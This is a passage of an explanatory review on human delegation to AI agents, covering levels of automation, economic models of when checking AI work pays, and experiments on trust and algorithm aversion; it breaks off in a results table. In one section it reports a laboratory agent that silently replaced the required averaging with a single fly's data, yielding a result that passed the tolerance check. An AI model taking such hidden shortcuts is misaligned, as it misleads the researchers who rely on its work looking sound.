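# Delegating to AI agents: when people direct them and when they defer to them

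## What it means to direct or to defer

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal, rather than only returning text. It can search a company's files, run code, fill in forms or send messages, and it chooses many of the steps itself. A person who gives work to an agent can direct it by deciding what it should do and how to judge the result, and by correcting it when needed. The person can also defer to it by letting its choice stand without forming an independent judgment of that choice. Delegation means handing over a task or decision, and a person who delegates may do either. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have written about the difference, often using inconsistent terms.

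### Three managers and one button

Suppose a company receives several hundred invoices a week. An agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, compares prices and quantities, and drafts a recommendation to pay, hold or query. The company pays an invoice only after a finance manager clicks "approve".

Ruth, Omar and Lena manage finance at three such companies, and all of them click it. Ruth wrote the agent's rules: an invoice may exceed its order by up to 2 per cent, and the agent must hold an invoice if the supplier's bank details have changed. She opens every exception, and each week she also opens twenty of the other invoices at random. Omar reads the agent's summary of each batch and approves the batch if the summary sounds sensible. Lena approves without reading anything.

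All three have delegated the matching, and an auditor with only the approval log could not tell them apart. Ruth directs the agent and Lena defers to it. Omar is harder to classify. He would stop a batch if the summary described something absurd, but he defers to the agent on whether a given invoice matches its order, because everything he knows about the invoices comes from the agent.

Ruth also leaves most invoices unopened, but she is directing the agent because she chose the rules and checks a sample to see whether it follows them. If she stopped checking, the rules would still be hers, but she would no longer know whether the agent was keeping to them. Directing and deferring therefore describe how a person treats a particular class of decisions, and the same person can direct one class and defer on another.

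Deferring can be sensible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists the properties of a task that should shape how someone delegates it. Two that matter here are how much work it takes to check the outcome and whether anyone can undo the effects. Lena's habit would do little harm if the agent only sorted invoices into folders, but it could do much more if the agent paid a fraudulent account.

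Some companies use auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking a person to approve each step, for example by paying every matched invoice under €500. Ruth could turn it on and still direct the agent, as long as she kept her rules and her sample. Lena would have fewer clicks to make, but almost nothing else would change for her.

Lena has kept the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They studied firms, where a poorly informed superior may do better to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal than to guess at an alternative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers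 keep the formal sign-off. That describes Omar's position as well as Lena's, since the agent's summary determines what information he has. Tony Bader, chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, makes the same point about shortlists and risk scores in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). He writes that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. His article is an opinion piece with no new data on how often this happens.

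### What to do and how to do it

Handing over a task means handing over many decisions, which fall roughly into planning decisions about what to do and what counts as done, and execution decisions about how to do it. Ruth's 2 per cent tolerance is a planning decision, while whether to search for an order by its number or by the supplier's name is an execution decision. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, uses this division in its research on working sessions with Claude and reports that people typically make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the execution decisions.

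The division is useful, but it can suggest that execution is only detail. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) separates delegating action from delegating discretion, meaning the judgment about what procedure to follow. Someone who relies on an airbag delegates only an action, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion.

This mattered in a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. Only a review of the agent's steps exposed the shortcut, which the lead researcher judged "numerically right but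 methodologically wrong". The researchers had made the planning decision and checked the result against it, but the agent's execution decision still removed the part of the analysis that gave it scientific meaning. Similarly, an invoice agent that matched by supplier and amount but ignored order numbers could pass Ruth's sample for months.

One response is to settle more of the "how" in advance. A software developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said, "if there are multiple approaches, I tell what is the correct approach". Developers in that study worked out plans with their agents early because they wanted less to review and repair later. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a planning tool that lists the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished work must meet) before the developer authorises anything. The developer can dispute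 any of them, and can later compare this record with what the agent built.

Verification, or checking an agent's work before accepting it, comes at the end of delegation and can take a lot of effort compared with the task itself. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities among the birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that might well take longer to read than the birthplaces would take to look up by hand.

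### Relying too much and too little

Four more terms describe how people can rely on a system well or badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of seeking information and using one's own judgment. Omar shows it if he approves an invoice marked "matched" even though the delivery note on his desk records that half the goods never came.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Suppose Lena did open every invoice in January, found no errors by March, and then stopped looking. She would then be less likely to see contrary evidence, whereas Omar had it in front of him. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its rare failures come when people have stopped expecting any.

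Accidents rarely show either tendency on its own. In *Automation as alien* (2014), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied automation for decades, recounts the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco. The autothrottle, which manages engine power, had switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed. Investigators blamed expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation, so complacency is at most part of the explanation.

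Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to refuse an algorithm's help even when it does better than a person. For example, a manager sees the agent mismatch one invoice and gives the whole job back to clerks, who make more mistakes.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This standard is demanding because it applies to each case. Tomašev and colleagues use the term trust calibration for a different standard, in which the level of trust in an agent matches its true capabilities. A person can meet this second standard and still catch very few errors. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 invoices right, and a manager who knows this rejects 50 at random. The manager's overall trust matches the agent's record, but on average the 50 rejections will include only two or three of the 50 errors. To do better, the manager needs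 a way to tell which invoices the agent got wrong.

An agent's presentation may also affect how much people rely on it. Anthropomorphic design gives a system human features such as a name, a voice, a personality or a job title. For example, a company might introduce its invoice agent to staff as "Penny from accounts payable".

### Two meanings of "escalation"

Researchers use "escalation" for two opposite moves. It can mean giving a machine a decision that a person used to make, as when an agent replaces a clerk in judging whether a price difference is acceptable. It can also mean passing work to a human checker, as when Ruth sends a disputed invoice to the head of procurement. Tomašev and colleagues use the word in roughly the second sense when they write of bringing people in by "ad-hoc escalation" where conditions are uncertain.

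This confusion matters when comparing results, because a finding that "escalation rose by a third" could mean that people gave up more decisions or examined more of them. "Escalation to an automated system" is a clearer name for moving a decision to a machine, and "request for further review" is clearer for passing work to another person.

### Levels of automation

Engineers ranked ways of sharing work with machines long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Sheridan later restated it in nine steps. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 2 it suggests many ways to do the task, at step 3 it ranks them, and at step 4 it recommends one. At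 step 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From step 7 it acts without asking, and the steps differ only in whether it always informs the human, informs the human on request, or does neither.

Sheridan wanted the scale to show that keeping a person "in the loop" is a matter of degree, and it does that well. But it doesn't distinguish between Ruth, Omar and Lena, who are all at step 5.

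*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. In the invoice case, the agent gathers and compares the documents with no human help, but a person still has to click to approve payment. At another company, a clerk might gather the documents and an agent recommend payment. The decision stage would look the same, but the manager there would have a source of information other than the agent, and so a better chance of noticing a missing order.

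Recent scales for AI agents have mostly returned to a single line. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a choice by the agent's developers, separate from how capable the agent is, and illustrate it by taking one model with one set of tools and one request through all five levels. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3 the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4 it has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation. Applied to invoices, the levels look like this:

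| Level | User's role | What happens to the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager does the matching and asks the agent to look up an order. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Manager and agent split the work, and the manager can take over the agent's share. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the matching and asks how to treat, say, partial deliveries. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for a sign-off or for a problem it cannot solve. |
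| 5 | Observer | The agent pays. The manager can read the log or switch the agent off. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a governance scheme for classifying agents that organisations build for their own use, already uses these levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

On this scale the three managers' agents are probably all at level 4, since each stops for approval. But Lena has made hers close to a level 5 agent without changing any settings. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and they observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries risks similar to one that needs none. Their levels measure the involvement a designer provides for, so a risk scheme based only on the level will miss how involved the user actually is.

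Ruth doesn't fit the scale for a different reason: her role changes from task to task, so no single number describes it. She set the rules alone, as an operator would, but the agent consults her on exceptions, she approves the payments, and she only observes most routine invoices. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four separate dimensions of authority, which suits her case better, but then combines them into five levels and aligns those with ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

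Even the labels mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant", at level 2, is the AI. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, at level 3. It is safer to ask who made each decision, and what that person knew at the time, than to rely on the labels.

### Kinds of evidence

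No single method can answer that question for every case. Economic models show when a person who wants a good result would hand over a task without checking the work. Their reasoning is exact, but their conclusions hold only as far as their assumptions about costs and accuracy do. Experiments can test whether people behave that way. They change one thing at a time, such as the accuracy of the advice or the job title of the agent, so they can identify causes. But most are too short to capture a habit like Lena's, which takes months to form.

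Usage records cover long periods of real work. They can show how often people interrupt an agent or turn on auto-approve, but a log of approvals alone cannot distinguish Ruth from Lena. Some of these records come from companies that sell agents and have an interest in how the results look. Surveys report what people say they want to hand over, which may differ from what they do hand over.

Fieldwork, like Passi and Singh's in the fly laboratory, can trace a single error from the goal through the agent's steps to the person who caught it, but it doesn't show how common such errors are. Incident reports show that a particular failure can happen, and sometimes how. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because nobody files a report when someone approves something without reading it and no harm results.

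## Economic models of when handing over work and not checking it pays

Lena approves her company's invoices without reading them. She may be careless or trust the AI agent too much, but she may also know how often it is wrong and have worked out that reading the invoices isn't worth her time. Economists study the last possibility by assuming that people know the odds of an error, have no psychological bias and choose whatever leaves them best off. Few people are like that, but models based on these assumptions show how much work would still go unchecked even if training removed every bias.

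### When a check is worth its cost

Lena's choice depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an item of the agent's work is wrong, and q the chance that a check catches the error. Let L be the loss she bears herself if an error gets through, and c the cost to her of a check, in time and effort. A check helps her only if there is an error and she catches it, so she should verify when

p × q × L > c

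Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of errors and takes effort she values at $20, and each error that gets through costs her $1,000 in lost bonus and clean-up time. If the agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time, a check saves her $24 on average (0.03 × 0.8 × $1,000), so she checks. She stops checking once the error rate falls below 2.5 per cent, because a check then saves her less than $20.

Now suppose the company upgrades its agent and the error rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent. Each error that gets through costs the company $5,000, and the company also pays for the time Lena spends checking.

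| | 3% errors, Lena checks | 2% errors, Lena doesn't check | 2% errors, Lena checks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors per 1,000 items | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 items | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Lena's cost per item | $26 | $20 | $24 |
| Company's cost per item | $50 | $100 | $40 |

The upgrade saves Lena $6 an item, but uncaught errors more than triple and the company's cost doubles. If she had kept checking the better agent's work, the company's cost would have fallen to $40.

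Skipping checks can be the right choice even if more errors go uncaught. If an error cost the company only $1,000, its costs would match Lena's and it too would be better off without the checks. The harm comes from the gap between her loss and the company's. At $5,000 an error, the company wants her to check whenever the error rate is above 0.5 per cent, but she stops checking at 2.5 per cent. Between those rates, she leaves work unchecked that the company would want checked. Without checks, the agent's error rate would have to fall to 0.6 per cent before uncaught errors returned to six per 1,000.

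### Small differences in checking ability

Lena could also match the invoices herself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include that option. Their worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking what comes back. Both run from 0 to 1. If she detects an error, she redoes the task from scratch. The chance that the task ends up right is

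(1 − d)p<sub>w</sub> + d p<sub>a</sub> + d(1 − p<sub>a</sub>)φ(s)p<sub>w</sub>

where p<sub>w</sub> is the worker's own success rate, p<sub>a</sub> is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s reveals an AI error. The three terms cover work she does correctly by hand, work the AI gets right, and AI errors that she catches and corrects. No term covers a worker who mistakes a correct answer for an error and spoils it.

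The worker gains b from a success, loses ℓ from a failure, and pays for her effort. Her net gain from checking is

(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ)p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] − C<sub>v</sub>(s)

This has the same form as p × q × L − c. The expression in square brackets takes the place of L. It is what she has at stake, reduced because her own attempt may also fail, minus C<sub>w</sub>, the effort of redoing the task. C<sub>v</sub>(s), the effort of checking, takes the place of c.

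The institution also gains or loses from the task, usually more than the worker does, and it bears only part of the cost of her effort. Huang and colleagues define "worker quality" as the value to the institution of whatever the worker chooses to do. A new AI system can lower a worker's quality without changing her skill, because it changes which choices benefit her.

The paper proves that each worker will do all the work by hand, delegate all of it without checking, or delegate all of it and check. The worker's payoff is linear in d, the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating a few tasks raises the payoff, delegating all of them raises it more. A tiny difference between two workers can therefore lead them to choose different options.

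In their numerical example, the worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI 65 per cent. Suppose two workers are equally efficient at the task (0.8 on the example's scale) but score 0.35 and 0.36 for checking ability. By the model's formulas, the worker who scores 0.35 does every task by hand, while the one who scores 0.36 delegates every task. She puts in about three-quarters of the maximum checking effort but catches only about 35 per cent of the AI's errors. About 74 per cent of her tasks come out right, compared with her colleague's 75 per cent, and the institution is slightly worse off. Delegating suits her because it saves her effort. A worker who scored 0.8 for checking would also delegate everything, but would get about 80 per cent right.

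A better AI can harm the institution more than this. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, an equally quick worker with almost no checking ability switches from working by hand to delegating without checking, and her success rate drops from 75 to 70 per cent. On the example's scale, her own payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8, while her value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below the example's minimum acceptable value of 6.4.

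These switches are abrupt partly because of how Huang and colleagues set up the problem. When they add a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the transition becomes smoother. Workers still over-delegate under this change, so that result is more robust than the abrupt switches.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays, using a published dataset. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15 while taking about a third less time. Under the model, these results mean that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The fit also assumes that the clinician delegated every case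 and chose the best level of checking, so it can't test whether people behave that way. Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration of how to use the model, not as a validation.

### Paying people to check a system that rarely fails

A company could try to keep Lena checking by giving her more to lose or gain. Under the rule, the stake she needs is c ÷ (p × q). With a $20 check that catches 80 per cent of errors, that is $833 when the agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time, $1,250 at 2 per cent, $2,500 at 1 per cent and $25,000 at 0.1 per cent. This is why her $1,000 stake was enough before the upgrade but not after it.

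Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. It is clearest when Lena's whole stake is a bonus the company pays for each correct item. At a 2 per cent error rate, a check is worth $80 to a company that loses $5,000 per error and costs Lena only $20 of effort, so both could gain from a deal. But it takes a bonus of $1,250 to get her to check, and the company has to pay it on 996 items out of 1,000, nearly all of which the agent got right without her. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational firm might do instead: limit or delay its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

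Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort must grow at least as fast as 1/p. For more complex schemes, such as a prize for a perfect batch, they prove a weaker lower bound, which grows with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral worker. This bound still grows without limit, so any scheme that pays only for accuracy becomes unaffordable if the AI gets good enough.

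The proof assumes payments can't be negative. A fine of $1,250 for each uncaught error would give Lena the same reason to check as the bonus, and she would rarely have to pay it, but she might not accept a job on those terms.

Yin and colleagues propose that the company instead plant errors in a small share of the agent's outputs, record the right answers, and pay the worker a bonus for each planted error she corrects. Her reason to check then depends on how many errors the company plants and no longer on how many the agent makes. If the company plants errors in 5 per cent of items, a bonus of $500 for each one she catches is just enough to cover the $20 cost of a check. The bonuses cost the company an average of $20 an item, however accurate the agent becomes.

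This works only if workers can't spot the planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier, since these look like the AI's natural failures. They report large savings in data-labelling costs, but in simulations where workers respond to incentives exactly as the model assumes. Real workers might resent the planted errors or learn to recognise them.

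It also helps if the agent's failures are predictable. Suppose the agent that makes 20 errors per 1,000 invoices makes 16 of them on the 100 invoices from new suppliers. The error rate in that group is 16 per cent, so a $20 check there saves Lena $128 on average. If she checks only those 100 invoices, about seven errors per 1,000 get through instead of 20, and her own cost falls from $20 to about $9 an item, even though the agent is no more accurate overall. Cachon, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing its output or fixing it. He also recommends making inspection quicker, which would lower Lena's c. If a check cost her $10, she would keep checking until the error rate fell to 1.25 per cent.

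### Who should have the right to decide

So far Lena has had the final say and the only question has been how she uses it. Aghion and Tirole ask who should have that right in the first place. In their model a superior and a subordinate can each spend effort finding out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who is informed picks her own favourite, worth B to her. A superior who is not informed accepts the subordinate's proposal, worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

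EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the gain from informing herself is therefore (1 − αe)B. If the subordinate is informed 90 per cent of the time and α is 0.9, that gain is only 0.19B. If the subordinate is informed half the time, it is 0.55B. A superior therefore has less reason to look into proposals from a capable and well-aligned subordinate, just as Lena has less reason to check an accurate agent.

A subordinate puts in less work if his superior is likely to overrule him, so a superior who is too overloaded to look into everything loses control but gets more initiative from him. That benefit mostly disappears when the subordinate is software, because an invoice agent doesn't try harder when Lena leaves it alone. Her remaining reason not to check is that informing herself takes more effort than it is worth.

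Aghion and Tirole also show that an uninformed superior can sometimes do better than approve every proposal. If she knows that one of the possible projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that the proposal isn't that project. Lena could similarly refuse to approve any invoice until the agent shows that the supplier's bank details match the ones on file. This would use her formal authority to rule out one expensive mistake, even though she would still know little about the invoice.

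Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an employer who has both a worker and an AI. The AI identifies the employer's best option with probability E at no extra cost. The worker can investigate, but this takes effort. If the AI has the right to decide, the worker's findings count only when the AI finds nothing, so her reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − E. If she has the right to decide, her findings always count and the AI is her fallback, so her reward is proportional to 1 − Eβ, where β is how much she values the employer's favourite option compared with her own. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when the decision is hers. When the AI decides and is usually right, she may put little effort into investigating.

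The worker's effort falls as the AI improves, whether she or the AI decides, so a better AI can be a bad investment. Athey and colleagues give a simple case in which the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The table applies their formula to the case where the AI decides and α is 0.9, meaning the worker's favourite option is worth 90 per cent as much to the employer as the best one.

| How often the AI finds the best option | How often the worker finds her favourite | Value to the employer (best possible = 1) |
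|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

The AI has to succeed about 89 per cent of the time before the employer does better than with no AI. That threshold is probably too high, because the worker in this example always finds her favourite option when she has no help. If she sometimes failed on her own, the threshold would be lower.

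Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer should hand decisions to the AI when it is very accurate or when the worker's interests are far from the employer's. The worker should decide when her interests are close to the employer's and having the final say leads her to put in much more effort. If her effort falls sharply as the AI improves, the employer may do best with an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows. The employer may even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the worker dislikes so much that she investigates to avoid them. Planting errors seems a better way to keep people alert, because the employer knows where the errors are and can remove any the worker misses.

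Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people choose how hard to work. In their model, this can happen because the AI is unreliable or because assistance changes how workers develop their skills.

### Predictions an experiment could test

A measured decline in vigilance could mean either that workers have become complacent or that they have stopped checking because it doesn't pay. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling participants the agent's true error rate and then changing it. Participants who check only when it pays should stop as soon as they hear that the rate has fallen from 3 to 2 per cent, while those who are becoming complacent should stop gradually, after a long run of correct results. If the experimenters then raised the loss per error from $1,000 to $5,000, participants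 who check only when it pays should start again immediately.

The rule also predicts that as the agent improves, uncaught errors will fall, jump when people stop checking, and then fall again. People have different costs and abilities, so they would stop checking at different points, and an average across many participants could hide the jumps. To detect them, researchers would need many decisions from each person at several error rates.

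Huang and colleagues' model implies that giving everyone the same AI should widen the gap between strong and weak checkers. Researchers could test this by measuring how well each person checks outputs with known errors before introducing the AI. They could test the contracting paradox by comparing a bonus for accuracy with a bonus for catching planted errors. As the AI improves, only the bonus for catching planted errors should keep its effect. To test Athey and colleagues' model, researchers could randomly give some participants the final say and see whether those participants do more research of their own.

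### Habit, blame and social cues

All of these models describe a decision made once by someone who knows the relevant probabilities. Lena makes the same decision hundreds of times a week, and she can learn the agent's error rate only by checking its work. If she stops checking when the rate is 2 per cent and a change in suppliers' invoice formats then raises it to 6 per cent, she should start again under the rule, but she has no way of knowing that. Huang and colleagues consider a worker who overestimates the AI, and find that she over-delegates more often. But the worker's belief is fixed in their model, so it can't show how a false belief might persist because she doesn't check. It also leaves out habit and the loss of skill over time.

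A single loss L doesn't capture blame well either. Huang and colleagues assign the worker the same loss for a failure however it came about, but a manager might be criticized little for an error that everyone attributes to the agent and heavily for wrongly overruling it. She would then have a reason to approve doubtful invoices even after checking them.

People also care how their use of AI looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers could win a contract extension based on an evaluator's feedback. They followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, even though it was just as accurate, and their performance suffered.

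Giving the agent a name or a job title doesn't directly change any of the four quantities in the rule. If a company calls its invoice agent "Penny from accounts payable", staff who already know its error rate should check it as often as before. If they check it less, the cause lies outside these models.

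## Experiments on when people hand a decision to an AI system

The economic models assume that Lena knows how often her agent is wrong, but participants in experiments usually have to guess, either from a few of the system's answers or from what they already think of AI. Researchers record when participants answer for themselves or let the system answer, and how precisely they instruct it. These choices could depend on how accurate participants believe the system is, how much they trust automation in general, what the task is, what is at stake and who would be blamed. There is good evidence about accuracy beliefs but very little about stakes.

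### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants would do at business school. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

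In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their estimates. Participants moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the experiments were set up. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's errors and then offered an all-or-nothing choice about whether to use it. Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who had seen no errors and who could follow the advice partially. The preference for algorithms also weakened in Logg and colleagues' experiments when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and lost accuracy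 as a result.

Later reviews examined when and why people reject algorithms, rather than whether they like them in general. *A systematic review of algorithm aversion in augmented decision making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) covered 61 articles and traced aversion to several causes, including people's expectations, their expertise and how much control they keep. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and proposed that people tend to prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for attention to someone's individual circumstances. That would explain why a person might welcome an AI system that detects fraud but object to one that conducts job interviews.

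The kind of error matters too. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged an AI system by what humans find hard. They took a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the system was bad overall, although an AI system can fail at an easy task and still do most of the work well. A manager might stop using an invoice agent that misreads a clearly printed date, even if it handles complicated contracts better than the clerks.

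### Beliefs about accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured such beliefs in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 240 adults in the United States to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten items of each. They provided the same simulated AI assistant for all three tasks and scripted it to get 30 per cent of the grammar items right, 60 per cent of the trips and 90 per cent of the picture questions. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

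The study estimated that a 10-point increase in how accurate people thought the AI was, on a 100-point scale, raised their odds of delegating to it by about 21 per cent, while a 10-point increase in their confidence in themselves lowered those odds by about 14 per cent.

These beliefs changed slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would require:

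change in belief = (f − m) ÷ (n<sub>0</sub> + t)

Here f is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief before that answer, and t is the number of answers seen, including the latest. n<sub>0</sub> is how firmly the person held the initial belief, measured as an equivalent number of earlier answers. Suppose someone starts at 70 per cent with an n<sub>0</sub> of 10, and the AI gets its first answer wrong. The belief should fall by 6.4 points, to 63.6 per cent. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave the belief in this example near 67 per cent. The researchers worked out n<sub>0</sub> by asking people in advance how they would react to a right or a wrong answer, so participants changed their beliefs less than their own predictions implied.

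This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which people react strongly to a few errors. But the main estimate averages over right and wrong answers, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured choices instead of beliefs. A small change in belief can lead someone who is nearly indifferent to stop delegating.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If a participant finished one task believing the AI 10 points more accurate, they started the next believing it about 3 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is strict, since someone who knows only that the same system does both tasks could reasonably take success at one as weak evidence about the other. In this experiment, though, the carry-over misled participants, because those who had just watched the AI fail at grammar were about to use it for a task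 it did much better.

Participants delegated less on grammar than on the other tasks. The AI was always worst at grammar, so this could reflect either people's attitude to the task or their experience of the AI's errors, and the design can't separate the two. An assistant that is right 30 per cent of the time on yes-or-no grammar questions does worse than random guessing, so participants had good reason to avoid it.

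### Muting an unreliable teammate

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose abilities varied, unlike the simulated assistant, which never improved or showed a surprising strength. The study used two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents built by entrants to an open competition. Each team picked two agents for a round, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

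In one part of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned ten points, but a wrong interruption lost five and shut the whole team out of the question. Players couldn't review an agent's answer before the agent gave it, but between questions they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. Players who left an agent unmuted were therefore choosing to defer to it on answers they hadn't seen.

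If p is the agent's chance of being right, an interruption earns 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive once p exceeds one third. But a team of strong players needs the agent to be right more often than that, because a wrong interruption also takes away the team's own chance to answer.

An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents more on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with the agents always on. The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily.

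However, 73 per cent of the muting decisions came later than the best moment, often after an agent had already lost points. That fits the slow updating in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. Another 18 per cent came about ten questions too early in a game of twenty, which looks more like algorithm aversion. One team asked to mute an agent immediately after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90 per cent confidence.

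In the other part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw what its two agents proposed, and then gave a final answer. Muted agents still made proposals, so a team could refuse to let an agent act but still take its advice. The teams' initial answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. Picking one of the two agents at random would have been right 59 per cent of the time.

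Teams with no answer, or little confidence in the one they had, adopted an agent's answer 96 per cent of the time. When the two agents disagreed, teams got better at choosing the right one over the tournament, with their success rate rising from 27 to 75 per cent. A researcher who watched the recordings judged that 55 per cent of revisions followed agreement between the agents and 35 per cent followed the players' own knowledge. Only 2 per cent followed the agents' stated confidence, which was a poor guide. When one agent backed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team usually kept its wrong answer.

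Nobody randomly varied the agents' accuracy in these tournaments, so an accurate agent may have won trust partly because it also gave better explanations. The players were also unusually well placed to judge an agent, since they knew the subject and heard the correct answers as they played.

### Trusting the system and still wanting to check

Some people trust automation more than others do before they have seen any results. Biswas and colleagues measured this general trust with a questionnaire. People who scored one point higher on its five-point scale gave initial accuracy estimates about 8 points higher. People with more general trust also delegated more.

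But people can trust a system and still check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people at a technical university in Milan, mostly computer science and engineering students, to answer questions about seven short videos each. After each video, participants inspected an answer attributed to an AI system and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether they would use it to summarise a similar video and, if so, with or without an independent check.

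Participants chose to use the AI with a check in 58.7 per cent of the 392 trials, rejected it in 29.1 per cent and delegated fully in 12.2 per cent. Their choices varied with trust as follows.

| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use with a check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
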